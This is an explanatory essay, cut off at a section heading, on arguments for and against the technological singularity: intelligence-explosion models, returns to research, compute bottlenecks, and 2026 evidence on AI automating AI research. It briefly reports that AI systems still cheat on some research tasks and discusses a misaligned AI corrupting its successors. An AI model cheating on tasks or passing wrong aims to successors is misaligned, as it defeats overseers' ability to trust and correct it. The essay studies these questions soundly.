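# Arguments against the technological singularity: conservatism, status quo bias and the case for caution

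## The singularity thesis and the argument for speed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machine intelligence causes changes too fast and too large for people to foresee or follow. The singularity thesis is the claim that such a point lies ahead. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s, and many who believe it also argue that humanity should build advanced AI soon because it could cure disease and end poverty.

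Critics object for largely unrelated reasons. Some think the evidence is weak, or point out that forecasts of upheaval usually fail. Others think the upheaval may well come, and want to protect existing things from it or proceed slowly because of the danger. Still others would rather spend the money and talent on helping people who are poor today. Defenders of rapid progress often answer that the critics prefer the present world only because they live in it, an error psychologists call status quo bias.

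### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good had the central idea by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a talk at IBM, Good (1959) said that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The widely quoted version of the argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth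 century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, was more interested in what would follow the arrival of minds greater than ours. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared that arrival to the centre of a black hole, with a world beyond it that we cannot understand. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word "singularity" in conversation for the point towards which accelerating technology seemed to be heading, though he apparently had in mind ordinary progress rather than superhuman machines.

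In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He compared its arrival to the evolution of human intelligence. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they tried something. Vinge argued that minds able to do this at much higher speeds would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass other animals, and that our models of the future would then no longer be useful. He considered AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement as possible routes to such intelligence.

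Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the thesis famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he argues from trends, saying that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its opening years, and that the curve of progress will look vertical before 2050. He also expects self-improvement to add to this growth. A thousand scientists, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, would get through a millennium of work in a year and use some of that time to make themselves smarter. He expects people to keep up by merging with their machines, and to live as long as they want.

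These are rather different forecasts. Kurzweil's trend lines, unlike Good's argument, depend on computers continuing to get cheaper. Kurzweil's figures for the end of the century are also hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that nobody can see past the singularity.

Vinge and Kurzweil also quote Good slightly differently. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this condition, while Kurzweil, who uses the same passage as an epigraph, ends the quotation just before it.

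### The self-improvement loop

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) observes that the three accounts share the premise that improvement must feed back into the process that produces further improvement. Training a model on its predecessor's output is not enough, because the new model will differ from the old one but may not be better.

Suppose a company has a system, AI₁, that can do the work of an AI researcher. The company runs many copies of it to design AI₂, which is better at intellectual work in general, and so at designing AI. When the company puts AI₂ to work on AI₃, the job goes faster or the improvement is larger. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the process in these terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He counts it as self-improvement even where people still do nearly all the work, and even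 where the gains soon fizzle out.

The speed of progress depends heavily on how long each trip round the loop takes. If each generation is better than the last but always takes a year, ten generations take ten years. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, starting with twelve months, then six, then three, any number of generations will fit inside two years. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it goes to infinity, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks to zero. Ord shows that AI capability could do this at a finite date only if the time per generation rapidly approached zero. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit would probably stop the process first, and the serious claim is that the pattern might last long enough to make AI far more capable.

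Recent definitions are more modest than Vinge's. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026), including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can deploy a better program almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years to build. They estimate that if AI reached the level of an expert researcher at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They also list frictions, including diminishing returns, and sceptics first dispute whether growth could be explosive despite them.

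Chan and colleagues report that, as of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the share of research work the systems complete under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. The systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others that experienced researchers can finish. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but are probably getting close.

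### Four claims

Someone who "believes in the singularity" may believe any or all of the following.

1. It can happen. Machines can surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves.
2. It will happen soon and fast.
3. It would be good.
4. We should hasten it.

None of these follows from the one before. Someone can think that engineers will one day surpass the human mind but expect the work to take three centuries. Vinge does move quickly from "it can happen" to "it will", arguing that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he doesn't say the result would be good. He says the aftermath could be "pretty bad" and names human extinction as one possibility. Good had written in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important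 thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

A person can also want superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, without wanting it soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) remarks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

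The main objections fall on different claims, and each leaves the objector free to accept a good deal.

| Objection | Claim in dispute | What the objector can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence for explosive growth is thin | It will happen soon and fast | It would be good if it did happen |
| Forecasts of upheaval usually fail | It will happen soon and fast | It can happen |
| Existing valuable things deserve protection | It would be good, all things considered | It is coming, and would bring great benefits |
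| The danger calls for caution | We should hasten it | It is coming, and would be good if it went well |
| Poverty should come first | We should hasten it | It would be good |

The charge of status quo bias applies to the lower three rows. It concerns people's reasons for thinking the change is bad or wanting to delay it, and has no bearing on how fast AI will improve.

A critic can't simply combine these arguments, because the call for caution usually starts from the belief that an intelligence explosion can happen and may happen soon. Ord warns that self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, and that a single AI with the wrong aims could corrupt all its successors. He thinks this might warrant speed limits on monthly gains in capability, or enforced pauses at set levels. These concerns assume that the self-improvement loop works, so someone who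 is sure it will fail has no reason to slow it down.

Most people are not certain that an intelligence explosion will happen, which softens the conflict. Even a one-in-ten chance is enough to make precautions sensible, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn. Chan and colleagues reason this way when they call the evidence preliminary and the stakes high enough to act on. But if reading the sceptics lowers someone's estimate from 50% to 1%, the harm she should expect from an explosion falls fiftyfold, and so does the benefit she should expect from hastening one. Her doubts therefore weaken the cases for both caution and speed, and make putting poverty first more attractive by comparison, since bed nets and vaccines work whether or not there is ever an explosion.

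### The argument for speed

The call for speed is as old as the singularity thesis in its familiar form. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good was talking about the species, whereas the current version of the argument is about individuals and has been stated carefully by Bostrom.

Bostrom first observes that doing without superintelligence is not safe either. Without it, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He also rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline to play without losing anything, and instead compares the choice to that of a patient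 with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up, and a successful operation would bring many years of better health.

Laid out in steps, the core of the argument is short:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, and many more live in pain or want.
2. Superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths and end most of the want.
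3. Human choices can make it arrive earlier or later.
4. So delay kills.

Few people dispute the death toll, but there is less agreement about what superintelligence could do about it. Bostrom expects cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to youthful health, and Kurzweil looks forward to machines that make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. People who doubt explosive growth or distrust bold forecasts will not accept that any of this is close. Even if superhuman AI is built soon, the cures may take much longer. Chan and colleagues caution that it might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. In that case, delaying the machine by a year would still delay the cures by a year, but they would come much later than the slogan suggests, and fewer of the people now alive would benefit.

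Suppose delay does kill. It still doesn't follow that we should hurry, any more than it follows from the deaths on a transplant waiting list that surgeons should skip the tests. To get from "delay kills" to "we should hasten it" takes further premises, and most of the quarrel is over these:

- The danger from AI itself is small enough, or would shrink slowly enough with waiting, that going early is still the better bet. Advocates of precaution and of a pause (a deliberate halt to developing or deploying the most capable AI) deny this, and Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait is an attempt to settle it with numbers.
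- The same money and talent would not do more good elsewhere. People who put poverty first deny this.
- The new world would not destroy things whose loss its benefits fail to justify. Conservatives about value, who hold that existing valuable things deserve preservation even when something better could replace them, deny this.
- The interests of people alive today should decide the question.

Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so he does not recommend speed at every stage.

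### Whose lives count

Bostrom openly adopts the premise about people alive today as one perspective among several. It is a version of the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, whether or not they ever exist.

Whether a government should hurry can depend on whether it takes the person-affecting or the impersonal view. In a hypothetical case, it can launch superintelligence now, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or wait thirty years and launch with a 1% chance. Success would end nearly all deaths. At the present rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during the wait, most of them already born. Lowering the risk by nine percentage points would save, in expectation, about 720 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive. On the person-affecting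 view, the government should therefore launch now. But if humanity would otherwise go on to include another trillion people, waiting would save 90 billion more lives in expectation, and on the impersonal view the government should wait.

The danger in this example is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify even if everyone survived it. On the impersonal view, such risks can outweigh almost anything else, because every later generation is at stake. But Bostrom expects the existential risk from other powerful technologies to rise, and thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could reduce it, so not all existential risks count against AI.

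He leaves the impersonal analysis of timing for later work. In a footnote, he mentions his 2003 result that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can in theory be the best choice if it lowers existential risk.

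## Is there enough evidence? Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect self-improving machines to gain intelligence so fast, and for so long, that they become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

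### The burden of proof

Thorstad starts by working out how much growth the thesis needs. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which is still slower than most advocates have in mind. They usually assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In the model in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

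Thorstad says the claim that growth will be explosive starts with a low probability, which only strong evidence can raise much. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, is not enough. The growth also has to last. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

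Some readers dispute Thorstad's initial scepticism about explosive growth. In the comments under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's working paper, one reader cites analyses in which economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run. If those analyses are right, the hypothesis that the pattern will roughly continue is fairly unremarkable. But population growth is part of the same history, and it slowed. Since the long record contains precedents for both hyperbolic growth and its end, we can't use it to decide how sceptical to be at the outset.

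Another commenter asks why the growth must be "sustained", when a few days of it might put machines in charge. The reply in the thread is that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter answers that the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents around, however growth continues afterwards. This seems right about the practical stakes. It also means that the burden of proof Thorstad sets is heavier for some versions of the thesis than for others. A thousandfold gain in 18 months needs extraordinary evidence, but an acceleration that packs several years of progress into one needs much less. Thorstad himself says that weaker economic claims are contentious but merit serious consideration.

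### Four obstacles to growth

The burden would matter less if nothing obvious stood in the way of explosive growth. Thorstad thinks that several things do.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Computer chips are a more relevant example. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and people while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold.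 Thorstad adds that this applies to machines too, since the problem gets harder no matter who is working on it.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks to limit self-improvement. Suppose a program has ten steps that each take a minute, and engineers make nine of them instantaneous. The program is now ten times faster, but it still takes a minute to run and will get no faster until somebody speeds up the tenth step. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power stations, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may have less room to improve than people assume, because mathematicians and computer scientists have been refining search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time.

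Growth also runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, crowded circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. But these limits mainly affect hardware. A company could still make progress by finding a better way to train models on the chips it already owns.

The last obstacle Thorstad raises is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty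 years, and explain what that could mean.

The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Strength in both games is usually measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist and fellow sceptic, notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, is now the obvious candidate.

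The first of the forum commenters suggests avoiding the measurement problem by counting labour instead of intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, even if each copy is no more intelligent than before. An economy in which machines did vastly more intellectual labour than people would be strange even if no single machine were a thousand times cleverer than Einstein.

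### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers rested the case for an explosion on the proportionality thesis: whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent systems grows in proportion. If a 10% improvement in the designer yields at least a 10% improvement in the next design, the gains continue indefinitely. As evidence, Chalmers says that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

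Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy improvements. It can't show that returns stay high after dozens of rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design one. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. But then he needs Turing's machines to have had some design ability of their own and the gap between Turing and everyone else to have been small, and neither is obvious. The Turing example would be hard to defend after this. Without it, Chalmers loses his evidence for the thesis, but the thesis could still be true.

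Bostrom's 2014 argument has more parts. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom offers several reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Engineers who had copied a human brain in software could soon simplify it and run it faster. A system could absorb a much bigger library or run on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but insufficient, because a few quick gains don't amount to sustained rapid growth. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or that a system might suddenly improve rapidly once it became good enough at general reasoning. Thorstad says these suggestions restate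 the hope behind the singularity thesis without adding evidence for it.

The growth rate depends on how recalcitrance changes. Let *I* stand for intelligence, and suppose the machine does its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to *I*. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of change is also proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential and possibly quite slow. Bostrom gets an explosion by letting recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*. The rate of change is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. He defends this assumption by pointing out that computing capacity doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort.

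Thorstad denies both halves of that sentence. He argues that intelligence did not double whenever capacity did, and that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He is clearly right about the history, but how much the correction slows an intelligence explosion depends on a comparison he never makes.

### What Walsh adds

Walsh shares Thorstad's worry about diminishing returns and adds some arguments of his own. He too expects superhuman machines. In 2016 he thought they were thirty or forty years away, and that people might have to program much of them painfully by hand.

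Thorstad's simplest point is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This counts against the idea that faster chips alone will produce a superior mind. It is a weaker objection to a feedback loop that begins with systems already able to do research, because a faster researcher gets more research done.

Walsh also doubts that the human level is a tipping point. Human intelligence is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to us, and he sees no reason why runaway growth should begin there. Advocates sometimes answer that humans are special because only we can build artificial minds, but this assumes that we are clever enough to build a machine that can start runaway growth, which is the point in dispute. A defender of the thesis can accept all this and say that the relevant threshold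 is whatever level allows AI to improve AI fast enough, which need not be the human level.

Walsh counts his argument about what he calls meta-intelligence among his strongest. He distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at learning tasks. When he wrote, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but being able to recognise speech didn't help improve deep learning, so human researchers had to do that work. Similarly, people can learn chess or Spanish far more easily than they can get better at learning.

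Walsh adds that intelligence may have limits besides those of physics. Primates with larger brains live in larger social groups, and that pattern implies that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Machines may face similar limits, though Walsh admits that nobody knows whether these are anywhere near the human level. Computational complexity sets a firmer limit. If solving a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Walsh concedes that such results usually describe the worst case, and that much of AI involves finding good-enough answers to problems that are intractable in theory. A machine could therefore be much better than people at designing machines without being able to solve every problem.

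### When do harder ideas prevent an explosion?

Thorstad warns that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. But a workforce that grows with every cycle also becomes very large, and his chip figures show the net effect of these two trends.

At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. If the research effort needed rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, each doubling of transistors would also have doubled the number of researchers. With twice the researchers and 14% more work, each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the one before (50% on Bostrom's assumption of constant effort). The doublings didn't speed up this way because the researchers were people, and better chips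 did not produce more of them. Real chip research also needs factories and equipment, which extra researchers can't simply replace.

Economists sum up the contest in one number, the returns to research, or *r*. With research fully automated, *r* is the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an example in which returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples that efficiency.

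Each doubling of capability requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each round of research is 2^(1/*r*) times as big as the last. But the AI doing the work is twice as productive as in the last round, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At *r* = 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The total time stays within about 41 months, however many doublings there are. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. At *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and the first five take 31 years in total.

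| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years | 1,023 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, even at *r* = 2, where each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before. So Thorstad's evidence about drugs, crops and chips can't rule out explosive growth by itself. He also needs *r* to be below 1, or to fall below 1 before the growth has gone very far.

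Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. One estimate has the training efficiency of language models doubling about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running a model of given ability has been halving about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months, between the two figures, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. They also report a finding that gives Thorstad some support. Researchers who studied algorithms of all kinds, not just AI, found almost no gain in efficiency over several decades in close to half of the algorithm families.

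Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set *r* at exactly 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, and on a steady path *r* is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of inputs. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple every year, *r* is between about 0.4 and 2.1. The explosion would fizzle out almost at once at the lowest value and be faster than in the top row of the table at the highest. Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models, and want AI companies to run experiments.

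*r* also doesn't have to stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model-building that it is good at and then stalls on the rest. If some piece of software already runs at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, its speed can at most double. This is a measurable form of Thorstad's bottleneck argument, though at present people can mostly only guess at the values. In the comments on Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a critic complains that simple equations conceal a murky process of estimation. The reply concedes that the figures for how far software can improve before it hits a limit are especially speculative, but adds that greater uncertainty should also raise the probability of a very dramatic explosion.

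### Would research run out of computers?

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

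How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that includes a number, ρ (rho). If ρ is zero or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is negative, the supply of chips limits how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. With equal weight on researchers and chips, the maximum speedup is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which is 32 for ρ = −0.2, about 6 for −0.4 and 2 for −1.

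So a small change in ρ can determine whether faster software progress counts as an intelligence explosion. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit thirty years of software progress into one, which easily meets Chan and colleagues' definition, even though progress would still face a bottleneck in exactly Thorstad's sense. A twofold speed-up would not meet that definition. The research group Epoch AI, which raised the objection, says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to use changes in relative prices to measure how far researchers and experimental computing power can replace each other, but its findings were inconclusive.

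Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that each experiment needs. Once training becomes twice as efficient, the chips that can run a hundred experiments today may be able to run two hundred, and training runs that now take months could also get shorter.

That reply assumes that algorithms keep improving while the stock of chips stays fixed. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives evidence against this, finding that algorithmic progress has been much faster for models trained with a lot of computing power than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the available computing power, after which capabilities stagnate. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected computers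 to get larger. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms.

In practice the stock of chips would grow. More capable models bring in more revenue, which AI companies use to buy more chips, and their revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year. This eases the bottleneck, but only as fast as companies can build data centres.

### The evidence from 2026

When Walsh wrote, AI did nothing to improve AI, but that has changed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots for short snippets of code, and coding agents later wrote and edited entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same essay's comparison of how well Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and human researchers make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time.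 Choosing what to try next is close to what Walsh meant by meta-intelligence, so these developments have weakened his strongest argument more than his others.

Use has also risen steeply. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents at the company rises from near zero in February to about $600 by late August. Such spending shows that researchers find the systems worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

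Thorstad's bottleneck argument gives a rough way to think about that. If the AI systems at Anthropic did their reported 26% of the research instantly and the other 74% went on as before, research overall would move 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require automating half the work, and a tenfold gain would require automating 90%. The calculation is crude, since the systems also do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and they help people with the rest. But it shows how the automated share of research can rise very quickly without progress visibly exploding.

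Cunningham and colleagues make a more careful attempt, asking when acceleration would become self-sustaining, so that AI systems could speed up progress without any growth in human researchers or chips. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On past evidence, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points at least double the research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point.

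Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with experience. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Early in that period there was no conclusive evidence of any productivity gain, but the company's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high, because people overestimate such gains and because research needs more than labour. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

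The threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of *r*. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest published figure, and everything else stays the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The fourfold gain exceeds that threshold, but the lower survey figures still fall short. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to each point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

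Direct tests of AI systems as researchers seem more favourable to Thorstad. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. If it can reach only the lower branches, it may strip them quickly and then be of little use until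 a taller robot replaces it.

An acceleration could also stay confined to a few kinds of work. Software optimisation suits AI because a program can check the result at once. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid gains are more likely there, and in mathematics, than in messier work. AI might then get much better at improving algorithms while doing little for the rest of the economy. That would be self-improvement, but well short of what Good or Kurzweil described.

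Watching the speed of progress will not settle the matter either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop of AI self-improvement can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons when the loop is weak. Self-amplification depends on whether each improvement adds more to the next round of research than the growing difficulty takes away.

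Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold call their calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They list bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Thorstad would answer that failing to rule something out is no reason to believe it, and he would be right about the claim of a thousandfold gain in 18 months. The weaker claim, that AI might soon compress several years of AI progress into one, is better supported now than when he published, because its supporters can cite a measured quantity that may be within a factor of two of the threshold and seems to be rising.

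## How cautious and bold AI forecasts have fared

Some people doubt the singularity without having a theory of how machines improve. People have predicted upheavals for a very long time and the world has mostly carried on, so these doubters expect it to carry on this time too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the clearest defence of this attitude in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post he wrote after reading Kurzweil's book.

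### Aaronson's reasons

Aaronson sympathizes with Kurzweil's hopes. He says that if he could press a button to rid the world of loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds before lunging for it. He also thinks a singularity is compatible with the laws of physics and might happen if humanity lasts long enough. He doubts only that it will happen before 2045, or even before 2300.

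Aaronson's main reason comes from theoretical computer science, where people can often state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it. Researchers learn to set such a problem aside and look for an easier one that they need to solve first. He thinks human-level AI depends on many easier questions that nobody can answer yet. He adds that the more distant a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He asks whether anybody before 1950 wrote a forecast of the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint.

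Aaronson had also tried AI himself. At twelve he set out to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, but he got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. At university he programmed robot footballers and learned a lot about making robots pass a ball, but little about intelligence. He came away thinking that a field can make exciting progress and still be a long way from its goal. If forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

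He gives two further reasons, which have little to do with dates. The first is that clever people already worry about the singularity, so he can do more good by working on something else. The second is the Doomsday Argument, according to which it would be a strange coincidence for us to live so near the start of a human history lasting billions of years. This counts against a long and glorious future, but it is consistent with an AI killing everyone next year.

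Aaronson finds it hard to accept that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Above a certain threshold, every computer can do whatever any other can, though some are slower, and he suspects that something similar is true of minds. If so, we could follow a mind ten thousand times faster than ours by playing its thoughts in slow motion. This is only partly reassuring, because following an hour of its thinking would take us more than a year.

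Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. An unsolved problem feels hard whether the solution is five years off or five hundred. Yudkowsky said heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before it was achieved. A reader at Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, complained that Aaronson gave no justification for his timescales of centuries and millennia.

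Aaronson's best argument is hard to reconcile with his guess that the singularity is a thousand years away. If nobody can tell how far away it is, a very wide range of dates is plausible, including some early ones. And the subroutine he could not write at twelve did not take centuries, since ChatGPT was answering the public's questions fourteen years after he wrote the essay.

### Two ways for nothing to change

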